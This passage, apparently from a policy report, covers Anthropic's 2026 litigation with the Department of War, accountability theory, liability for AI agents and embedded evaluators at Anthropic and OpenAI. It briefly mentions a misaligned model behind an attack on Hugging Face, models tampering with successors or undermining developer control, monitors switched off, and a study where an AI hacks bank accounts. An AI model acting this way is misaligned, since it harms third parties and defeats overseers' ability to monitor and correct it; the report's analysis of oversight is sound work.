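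In March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the designation made under the older statute and both wider bans. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The final rulings also reached opposite results. The right-hand column below follows Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

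| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk it covers | "An adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function |
| Does motive matter? | Yes, and open disagreement about terms is not sabotage | No |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against public criticism | The department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
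| Notice | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | Urgency justified a response afterwards, and any error was harmless |
| Result | For Anthropic on most claims | For the department, by two votes to one |

The two courts disagreed about why the government acted, but their readings of the statutes were compatible. The statutes' definitions differ, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower one. Anthropic refused and publicly explained its refusal in the same week, so it is hard to tell which of the two the government was reacting to. *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026), a post on the law blog Dorf on Law, raised this difficulty in March when it questioned the claim of retaliation. Judge Lin had the better evidence on the wider bans, because Hegseth's announcement of them attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric".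 The refusal alone explains more of the narrower decision to remove Claude from military systems.

The D.C. Circuit's majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes how Claude behaves each time it trains a new version, and that the department needs new versions. It said the definition of risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority has a point, because tests can miss behaviour that a developer has trained into a model. But every AI developer shapes its models in training, and the government conceded before Judge Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If training is enough to count as manipulation, the secretary can designate any AI supplier, and the supplier's best protection is to agree to his terms. Judge Karen Henderson made much the same objection in her dissent, and would have limited "manipulate" to deliberately deceptive or subversive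 acts.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. For now, the department may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them, but it may not enforce Hegseth's ban on all other dealings with Anthropic, which the government admitted had no basis in statute. Contractors may be more cautious than the law requires. According to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised them to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products altogether.

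### What other laboratories accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of the ban on Anthropic, and published extracts. The agreement allows the department to use the model for all lawful purposes. It bars the department from letting the model independently direct autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. In early March, after public criticism, OpenAI and the department added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased personal data.

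The weapons clause adds little, because it relaxes whenever the department relaxes its policy. The surveillance clause is stronger, since the government may otherwise be able to buy such data lawfully. However, the word "intentional" leaves room for information gathered as a by-product. Amodei told his staff in a memo that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal was "safety theater".

Other developers reportedly accepted similar language. Elon Musk's xAI agreed to all lawful uses in February. The Information reported in April that Google's agreement stated that its AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no veto over lawful operations.

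OpenAI said it would run its models from the cloud, keep control of its safeguards and involve staff with security clearances. If so, it can see and affect more of what happens than Anthropic could. Anthropic cannot view the military's prompts, and it cannot change or switch off a model once the department has installed it. Claude Gov, the version made for national security users, records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic has no access to them. The department therefore excluded Anthropic partly because it might interfere, but accepted OpenAI, which had kept more means of interfering. This suggests that the department's main concern was who would make the final decisions, rather than the technology.

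Anthropic would therefore probably never have discovered a breach of the two limits it had been promised. In classified work, the department does most of the checking itself, and it has been short of people to do it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) notes that Congress's audit office found the department's Responsible AI council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Only three of its ten authorised Responsible AI jobs were filled in February 2026. The department's inspector general and the congressional committees on defence and intelligence can ask for classified records, but they need a reason to look. Private lawsuits rarely help, because people can seldom prove that a secret programme watched them. The Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to foreign intelligence surveillance for that reason in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013).

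### The argument for public authority

The government's argument has four steps.

1. Officials who answer to voters should decide how the country fights and spies.
2. A supplier that forbids some lawful uses takes part of that decision for itself.
3. The law already forbids what the military should not do.
4. The government may therefore insist on all lawful uses and exclude a supplier that refuses.

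Amodei accepts the first step, writing that the department, not private companies, "makes military decisions". But that leaves open which officials should decide. Members of Congress also answer to voters, and allowing "all lawful uses" lets the executive branch decide every question Congress has not addressed. Voters cannot punish a secretary for a programme that is kept secret from them.

One objection to the second step is that the department can buy from another company, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. But switching only works while a rival's model is about as good and comes without the same limits. Michael also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, an officer under attack might have had to wait for the company to respond.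 His account is the best evidence for the government's complaint about a veto, although Judge Lin found no sign that Anthropic had sought any other role in military operations.

The third step is the weakest, because for autonomous weapons "lawful" means little more than what the department currently permits. No American statute bans these weapons. The main rule is a department directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and a defence secretary can rewrite it. The law of war still requires soldiers to distinguish civilians from fighters, but it sets no figure for how reliable a machine must be.

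Nobody in the case disputed that the department may choose its suppliers. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, defended the designation but accepted that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business" (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). The four steps support ending a contract, but not Hegseth's order to cut Anthropic off from companies' purely civilian business. For example, a bakery chain that supplies an army base takes no decision away from a general by using Claude in the rest of its business.

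### The argument for private refusal

A supplier's case for limiting government use starts from the ordinary freedom to choose what to sell. Pfizer, for example, restricted sales of its drugs in 2016 to keep them out of executions. This did not force American states to abolish the death penalty, and some looked for other drugs or methods. The argument is weaker when a seller has few rivals, because its refusal then comes closer to deciding for the state. That objection applies somewhat to frontier models, which only a handful of companies make, but it was weak in February 2026, when other developers were willing to sell.

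Anthropic's next premise was that a developer knows what its model cannot do safely. The department could reply that it tests every new version of Claude in the situations where it plans to use it, and that its officers know those situations better than Anthropic does. Warnings about reliability also go out of date as models improve. A fault is a reason to tell the buyer, and perhaps to refuse to sell the model for a use where the fault could kill people. Unreliability is a much weaker reason for the surveillance limit, since a perfectly reliable model would make mass surveillance easier.

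The surveillance limit depends mainly on the third premise, that the law has gaps and contracts can fill them. Nobody elected Anthropic to fill them, which is the same problem critics see in private standards bodies. Another company could use the same freedom to forbid the military from defending an ally that the company's founders disliked. A contract also covers only one supplier's model, so the department can get around it by using another supplier's.

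The supplier's best reply is that its limit isn't permanent, because Congress can still act, but this supports only a temporary limit. If Congress debated a use and expressly authorised it, a company that still refused could no longer point to a gap in the law and would have to rely on conscience. Anthropic made both arguments, calling the legal framework outdated and saying that removing the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". A company can reasonably refuse work on grounds of conscience, but it cannot then claim to be acting because the legislature has not.

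### A lawful use that Congress never considered

Suppose a military unit that protects bases buys phone location records and shopping histories from data brokers. It wants a model to write a profile of every adult in the United States and flag anyone who might be a threat. The Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that the government generally needs a warrant to obtain a person's past location records from a phone company. Agencies have argued that the ruling does not cover data they buy. Suppose a court agrees and the plan is lawful.

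Congress has debated government purchases of personal data, and in 2024 the House passed a bill to restrict them, which the Senate did not take up. If we assume that Congress has never considered having a machine read all of this data and draw conclusions about everyone, it had little reason to forbid the practice, because nobody could afford it. If an analyst needed an hour to profile each of the roughly 260 million adults in the country, the job would take 130,000 analysts a full year. If a model could write each profile for ten cents, the job would cost $26 million. Justice Samuel Alito observed in a 2012 case about GPS tracking that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were practical rather than legal.

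The unit could go ahead under the argument for public authority, because no law forbids the plan. But no elected official chose this result, unless the secretary or the president approved it personally, and voters would probably not know about it. The plan satisfies the third step of the argument but undermines the first.

Anthropic's contract would forbid the plan, which seems the better result, at least until Congress has considered it. But the company might never find out about a breach, and OpenAI's added clause would protect people only if somebody checked how the unit used the model. The department could also use a supplier with no such clause.

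A different example favours the government. Suppose dozens of armed boats attack a navy ship while the enemy jams its communications, and the crew has seconds to respond. An autonomous defence might save the ship, and Congress may never have considered that situation either. A general ban on lethal autonomous warfare would forbid such a defence, and it would be absurd to require the captain to call the supplier first.

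In both examples, the gap in the law is a reason to ask Congress, but neither side's preferred contract would lead to that. A statute could require the department to tell the defence and intelligence committees, in secret if necessary, whenever a supplier refuses a use that the department considers lawful. The committees could then ask the inspector general to check the model's usage records, including the risk scores that Anthropic cannot see. The department could still buy from a more willing company, but members of Congress would know what use it had asked for and could decide whether to forbid that use.

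## What accountability requires

Members of Congress who learned how the military was using a model could question the officials in charge and cut their budget. People call this accountability, but they use the same word for a published safety report, an apology or a fine. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, proposed a narrower meaning that researchers can check against the facts. He defines accountability as a relationship with these parts:

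- an actor, meaning the person or organisation whose conduct is in question
- a forum, meaning the particular body that the actor answers to, such as a court, regulator or board
- a duty on the actor to explain and justify its conduct
- questioning, so that the forum can ask for more than the actor chose to offer
- judgment, in which the forum approves or condemns the conduct
- consequences that the actor may face as a result

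Scholars have argued over whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Bovens includes them because without them the actor is only volunteering information. The possibility of consequences is enough, and someone other than the forum may impose them. For example, the European Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to open up its work on AI standards, but the European Parliament can act on the Ombudsman's findings.

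Bovens also counts bad publicity as a consequence, which makes his definition fairly broad. A company that feels obliged to answer a journalist's questions could meet it, even if the resulting article has no lasting effect on the company.

### Four things that resemble accountability

| | AI example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | A developer publishes a report on its model's dangerous abilities | A forum that can question the developer |
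| Responsibility | An engineer knows that her careless change made an agent delete a customer's files | Anyone who asks her about it |
| Answerability | A developer must answer a committee's questions, but nobody can act on the answers | Consequences |
| Legal liability | An insurer settles a customer's claim on secret terms | An explanation, and a judgment of the conduct |

Control also differs from accountability because it includes orders given in advance, whereas a forum looks back at what an actor did. The two still affect each other, since a manager who expects questions next year may decide differently today.

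### Many hands

A forum first has to find the right actor. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. Companies have the same problem. At OpenAI, different people saw the first warning signs, let the evaluation continue and later restarted it, and each could say somebody else had known more.

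Thompson would hold people responsible to the extent that they helped cause an outcome and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He thinks that two common responses, blaming whoever is in charge and blaming everyone, both distort responsibility. The person in charge may have had no way of knowing about the problem, and blaming everyone treats an employee who ignored a warning the same as one who never saw it.

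In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson rejects several excuses. If "someone else would have done it" were a valid excuse, it would excuse everyone involved, and nobody would be responsible. Executives who should have known that a certain kind of mistake was likely cannot plead ignorance because they did not foresee the particular mistake that occurred.

He concedes that the harm can still exceed everything the individuals deserve blame for. He proposes appointing overseers in advance to find and repair faults in how the organisation works. If they neglect that job, a forum will know whom to question. The overseers need to be independent, but they also need inside knowledge, which often comes from friendships with the people they oversee.

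Voting can make the problem worse. Suppose three reviewers assess a model's cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and the company releases the model if a majority accepts each risk. If each reviewer rejects a different risk, every risk still passes by two votes to one, and the company releases the model even though all three reviewers think it is unsafe.

*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) describes a proof by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees that if a procedure of this kind always leaves someone responsible for the outcome, and never splits the responsibility into fragments, a single person must be making the decision. This gives a company a reason to let the reviewers advise and one person decide, though the company would then depend heavily on that person's judgment.

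### Responsibility gaps

The problem of many hands is that there are too many candidates for blame, but with a machine that learns there may be none. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that such a machine can act in ways its maker could not have predicted even in principle. People are normally responsible only for what they can control, so neither the maker nor the user seems responsible. As *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) summarises the argument, society must then either ban the machine or accept a "responsibility gap". After Matthias, Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons.

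*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) divides replies to the accountability gap into camps. Fatalists think nobody can close the gap, while deflationists think existing institutions can cope with it. Others look for new forms of responsibility, such as a duty to put things right afterwards.

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the responsibility gap a "mirage". It argues that an AI system cannot bear responsibility, so all of it stays with people: designers answer for the architecture, deployers for the setting, and operators for checking the output. But a human does not deserve blame just because the machine cannot take it.

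A better reply to Matthias is that people control whether to release an unpredictable machine. A dog's owner cannot predict whom the dog will bite but can still answer for letting it off the lead. Developers know that agents sometimes exceed their instructions, so they can answer for releasing one without safeguards.

That leaves a smaller gap, for harm that nobody could reasonably have expected and that happened despite everyone taking proper care. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for it, but a forum can still require someone to explain what happened, and the law can require someone to pay. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises the harder case of an agent that trades shares through bank accounts it controls and may have no human operator, so a forum might not find anyone to question.

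### The moral crumple zone

When nobody is clearly to blame for a failure, people may blame whoever was closest to it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that this often happens to the human operators of automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

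One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The stall warning went silent at the steepest angles and sounded again when a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct move. Airbus knew that this type of sensor could ice up, but nobody had yet replaced the ones on this plane. American news reports still concentrated on the pilots.

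The pilots made a terrible mistake, and Elish does not deny it, but she argues that their share of the blame was much larger than their share of the control.

She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The blame fell on its manufacturer. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and the public learned of the accidents only after months of inquiry. She suggests that moral crumple zones are more likely to form just after a well-publicised accident.

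Elish writes about public perceptions, mostly in America, but the law can produce the same result. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software failed to recognise her. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, but the safety driver, who had been looking away from the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

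Experiments give mixed support to the idea. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,800 people to imagine a two-member bank team that had made a harmful lending mistake. They didn't say which member had caused it. Participants rated the human 7 to 14 points more responsible, out of 100, when the other member was an AI system than when it was a person. This happened even when participants imagined being that human.

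*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) found the opposite in one situation. When a user in the study's story told an AI system to make money and it chose to hack bank accounts, people gave the system 78 points of blame and the user 45. When the user had ordered the hacking, the user got 87 and the system 47. When the story included a developer, people also saw the developer as a major cause and the user as less of a cause.

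People seem to blame whoever they think had a choice, so a company can influence who gets blamed by how it describes a job. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a nurse whose job is to check a medical chatbot. If the chatbot recommends a dangerous drug and she misses the error, she gets the blame. Calling her the "human in the loop" suggests she had a real chance to catch it, whether or not she had the time or information to do so.

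### Naming one person for each decision

Rosenbacke and colleagues want every consequential decision to have a named owner. They argue that AI affects the world only after somebody decides to release it, expand it or let it run. The company should therefore record who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo the action. It should do this beforehand, because an objection recorded afterwards could not have changed anything. They accept that the record alone provides only answerability. It provides accountability if a review can lead to a correction, a repair or a sanction.

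Naming someone could also create a scapegoat. A company might name a junior compliance officer while its executives still make the decisions, leaving the officer as a moral crumple zone who takes the blame for them. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the named person to be senior, and Thompson's criteria suggest that this person must also have been able to refuse. The company should remain liable too, so that it gains nothing by blaming an employee.

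Personal blame can also lead to defensive decisions, as when a surgeon refuses the sickest patients. Suppose 100 managers each do careful work and then approve a product with a 1% chance of causing serious harm. On average, one of those products will cause serious harm, even though the manager who approved it was as careful as the other 99. Punishing that manager would teach the others to avoid approving anything.

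The best reply is Rosenbacke and colleagues' proposal to judge how a decision was made rather than how it turned out. Reviewers would ask whether the manager disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered warnings in writing and left critics alone. A manager who ignored a serious warning would fail the review even if no harm followed.

Reviewers who know how a decision turned out may find it hard to judge the decision on its merits. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed in 1988 that people rate the same decision as worse when they hear that it ended badly. Some reviewers could work without knowing the outcome, and reviews could also cover decisions that ended well. Reviewers would still need to judge the substance of each decision, or a manager could defend a reckless choice with perfect paperwork.

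British banking law already works roughly this way. Since 2016 senior managers at banks have had written statements of their responsibilities, and regulators can punish those who fail to take reasonable steps. In 2018 a botched move to a new computer system locked many TSB customers out of their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million, and later fined its former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to check properly that a supplier was ready.

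### Liability and the problem of proof

Most forums decide for themselves whether to take up a case, but a victim can start a lawsuit. The court can then demand documents, question witnesses, judge the conduct and award damages.

- **Contract.** A customer can sue its supplier, but the contract often caps the damages.
- **Negligence.** A stranger can sue someone whose carelessness caused harm, although courts often reject such claims if the loss is purely financial.
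- **Product liability.** An injured person can sue the maker of a defective product, often without proving carelessness.

Businesses have had little success blaming their software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

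Causation is often harder to prove. A claimant normally has to show that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct, and Carro and Lagnado point out that AI supply chains involve many actors and intricate technology. Even good evidence of a fault's average effect may not be enough. Suppose a careless update raises an agent's rate of wrong payments from 2 to 3 in every 10,000. Each victim can show only a one-in-three chance that the update caused their wrong payment. If a court requires more than a 50% chance, every claim fails, even though the update caused a third of the wrong payments.

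The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by AI systems. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved a relevant fault, courts could sometimes have presumed that the fault led to the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Each country's own law therefore still mostly governs claims based on fault.

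A revised EU Product Liability Directive fills part of the gap. It covers software, including AI, that reaches the market after 9 December 2026, and has its own rules on disclosure and presumptions. But only individuals can claim under it, for harms such as injury, damage to private property or loss of personal data, so a company that loses money because of a faulty agent has to rely on other law.

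Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the Trump administration favours lawsuits over new rules, but experts doubt that current US law covers AI agents that act against their instructions. The main federal hacking statute, for instance, generally applies to people who gain access knowingly or intentionally. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expects conflicts over who pays.

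Members of Congress have proposed several ways to assign liability for AI. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make both the operators and the developers of agents liable for hacking under civil and criminal law (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

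The civil penalties in the SAFE AI Act's outline would normally go to the government, but the later discussion draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, Hashim and colleagues report. That liability could help a victim like Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI.

*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) argues for strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, so that a firm cannot defend itself by pointing to its agent's apparent reasoning. It also says courts and regulators should rely on logs that the surrounding software records automatically, rather than on the agent's own account.

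Strict liability would give developers a strong reason to prevent harm, but deployers might take less care if the developer always paid. Courts could reduce this problem by dividing damages according to fault. Strict liability is also a weak deterrent against catastrophes, because a company worth $10 billion can lose no more than that, even if it causes $100 billion of damage.

### A payment approved at the end of a shift

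Suppose a food wholesaler uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. A developer built the agent, and a consultancy configured it to update suppliers' bank details from emails. A clerk at the wholesaler approves each payment. A criminal posing as a meat supplier emails new bank details, and the agent accepts them. The clerk approves a €400,000 payment, her 300th of the day, in the eleventh hour of her shift. Her screen shows the supplier's name and the amount, but not the change of account.

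| | Developer | Consultancy | Wholesaler | Clerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Sold an agent that trusts fraudulent emails | Let emails change bank details | Gave one clerk 300 approvals and a poor screen | Approved the payment |
| Forum | The consultancy, then a court | The wholesaler, then a court | The unpaid supplier, then a court | Her manager |
| Duty to explain | Little, until somebody sues | A fault report, under its contract | Must tell the supplier why it has not paid | Must explain at once |
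| Questioning | By lawyers, perhaps a year later | By the wholesaler's staff, within weeks | By the supplier, within days | By her manager, the next morning |
| Judgment | Was the agent fit for sale? | Was the set-up careless? | Does it still owe the money? | Did she check? |
| Consequences | Damages of up to €20,000, the cap in its contract | Damages of up to €50,000, the cap in its contract | Probably has to pay the €400,000 again | A warning or dismissal |

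If every claim succeeds up to its cap, the developer bears €20,000 of the loss, the consultancy €30,000 and the wholesaler €350,000. All four parties probably meet the "but for" test, since any of them could have prevented the payment. The clerk loses no money directly, but she is judged soonest, by a manager who may have set her workload and has a reason to blame her. She could become the moral crumple zone without anyone planning it.

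The new liability rules might not change much for the wholesaler. The EU directive does not let companies claim compensation, and a law about harm to third parties might not protect a business that chose to use the agent. The wholesaler could protect itself better by negotiating a higher liability cap and the right to question the developer directly after a failure.

It could also have named the director who allowed bank details to be changed by email with only one approval. A reviewer would ask the director whether the consultancy had warned of fraud, whether anyone had tested the set-up, and what happened when clerks complained about their workload. The clerk would still have to explain her approval, but the reviewer would judge it by what a careful person could have checked on that screen in about two minutes.

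## Audits, supervisors and reporting laws compared

Like the wholesaler's director, frontier developers will face harder questions from reviewers they did not choose and cannot dismiss. How much an overseer can achieve depends mostly on who appoints and pays it, what it may see, what it may publish, what it can stop, and who oversees it. American companies and legislatures tried several designs in 2026. Most are called "independent", but they differ widely on these points.

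### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the president's preferred name for AI). It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains:

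1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and stop it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board hears from all of them and makes sure that the company deals with the problems they find.

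Large banks have long organised risk control in roughly this way, and an auditor who reports to independent directors is in a better position than one who reports to the chief executive. But the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", states no consequence for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, welcomed the auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders.

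The accord had no dates either until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's Super Intelligence Force. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The commitment on board committees is weaker, as each company "will aim" to have its committee meet by 31 January, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

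The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The company also negotiates what the auditor will see. A company that openly missed the deadline would face no legal consequences, though one that falsely told the public it had complied might face a deception case from the Federal Trade Commission.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the president's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". Amodei's description fits the text better, because the accord mentions that laws might one day codify its measures. Nobody has yet specified what an audit covers, so almost anything could count as the third layer.

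### Assessors inside the companies

Outsiders used to test a model mainly in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the failure that led to the Hugging Face attack, because that failure arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also do its worst damage inside the company, for instance by tampering with its successor. Much of the risk depends on procedures that outsiders cannot learn from the model alone, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use of it. Apollo, which tests whether models deceive their developers, would gain work from this conclusion, but OpenAI's timeline supports it.

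Anthropic moved first, in October, when it began giving company equipment, desks and the use of internal tools to six employees of METR, the nonprofit that had also examined OpenAI's agents (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require redactions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access and computing credits.

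Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that an evaluator should not depend on the company or hold equity in it. It also names Accenture, a consultancy, as another evaluator. Accenture has a large partnership with Anthropic to sell services built on Claude. Accenture is big enough to survive without the partnership, but the arrangement still fits poorly with the condition that evaluators not depend on the company.

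Anthropic's right to redact greatly limited the evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been removed, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

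Redactions had mattered much less in the spring. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* reviewed misalignment risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. The subject probably explains the difference, because rivals would most like to read evidence on how quickly AI improves AI. A legislature would need the same evidence to limit the pace of that improvement.

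OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors, whose protocols it describes in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

- Apollo has six people inside the company for four months. They look for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control, and for whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is to study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It sets its own priorities, but only within that run.
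- Transluce, a research group, has staff on site for six weeks to judge how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, helps to monitor and debug training. Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says the last of these looks a lot like contract work. Under the terms Apollo accepted, which he quotes, OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to describe the limits of the work "meta-transparency" and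 treats it as essential.

Employees' statements are harder to publish. Suppose an engineer tells an assessor that her team switched off a monitor for a weekend. Apollo may report this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not that it concerned a monitor. The rule reasonably protects OpenAI against gossip, but it often prevents an assessor from quoting its best source.

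In September, Altman had promised outsiders "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz agrees, though he praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily. He adds that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the accord without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge. Temporary projects with scopes that the company agreed in advance may therefore already count as the accord's third layer.

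Gyges (2026), the harshest critic of the arrangement at Anthropic, concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges argues that METR has too few people, and that its staff have friends at the AI companies and work in a building that also hosts some of the companies' employees. An accountant with such ties would have to step aside. METR disclosed these ties itself and has criticised Anthropic's work in public, so the charge of capture seems overstated. Gyges's stronger objection is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. A contract with a fixed term and a public notice period would at least make it embarrassing to remove an assessor during an inconvenient investigation.

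### Private overseers with a public licence

The independent verification organisations in the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills would also be private, but a regulator would oversee them. The idea draws on a proposal for "regulatory markets" that Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic have developed since 2019. A government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum level of risk. It licenses private regulators that can show they will achieve those outcomes, and requires each AI company to buy oversight from one of them. It then monitors the results and withdraws the licence of any that fail. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that the UN's scientific panel lists regulatory markets among its options.

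The attraction is that private firms can pay enough to hire AI specialists and can try different methods, while officials need only judge the results.

Overseers are difficult to judge by their results if the harm is rare. Suppose a strict overseer's clients have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year and a lax one's clients have a 3% chance. After five years, the strict overseer has a 95% chance of a clean record and the lax one has an 86% chance. The government would usually see two clean records, and the lax overseer would probably be cheaper. Officials would therefore have to look at near misses and repeat some of the tests themselves, which requires much of the expertise they had hoped to buy.

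Credit rating agencies are a discouraging precedent. American regulators officially recognised them, and sellers of securities chose and paid them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, reported in 2011 that Moody's had downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it gave its top rating in 2006.

Changing who chooses and pays auditors can make audits more accurate. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which researchers worked with the state regulator to change the rules for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants. For those plants, the regulator assigned an auditor at random, paid a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the readings. It later added bonuses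 for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several rules together, it does not show how much the payment alone mattered. A federal AI bill could copy all of these rules, but there are so few frontier developers and qualified testers that random assignment would have few possible pairings.

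### The state reporting laws

Three states have gone further than the accord by making some duties compulsory, although federal efforts could still displace their laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply to those that also have over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who raise concerns.

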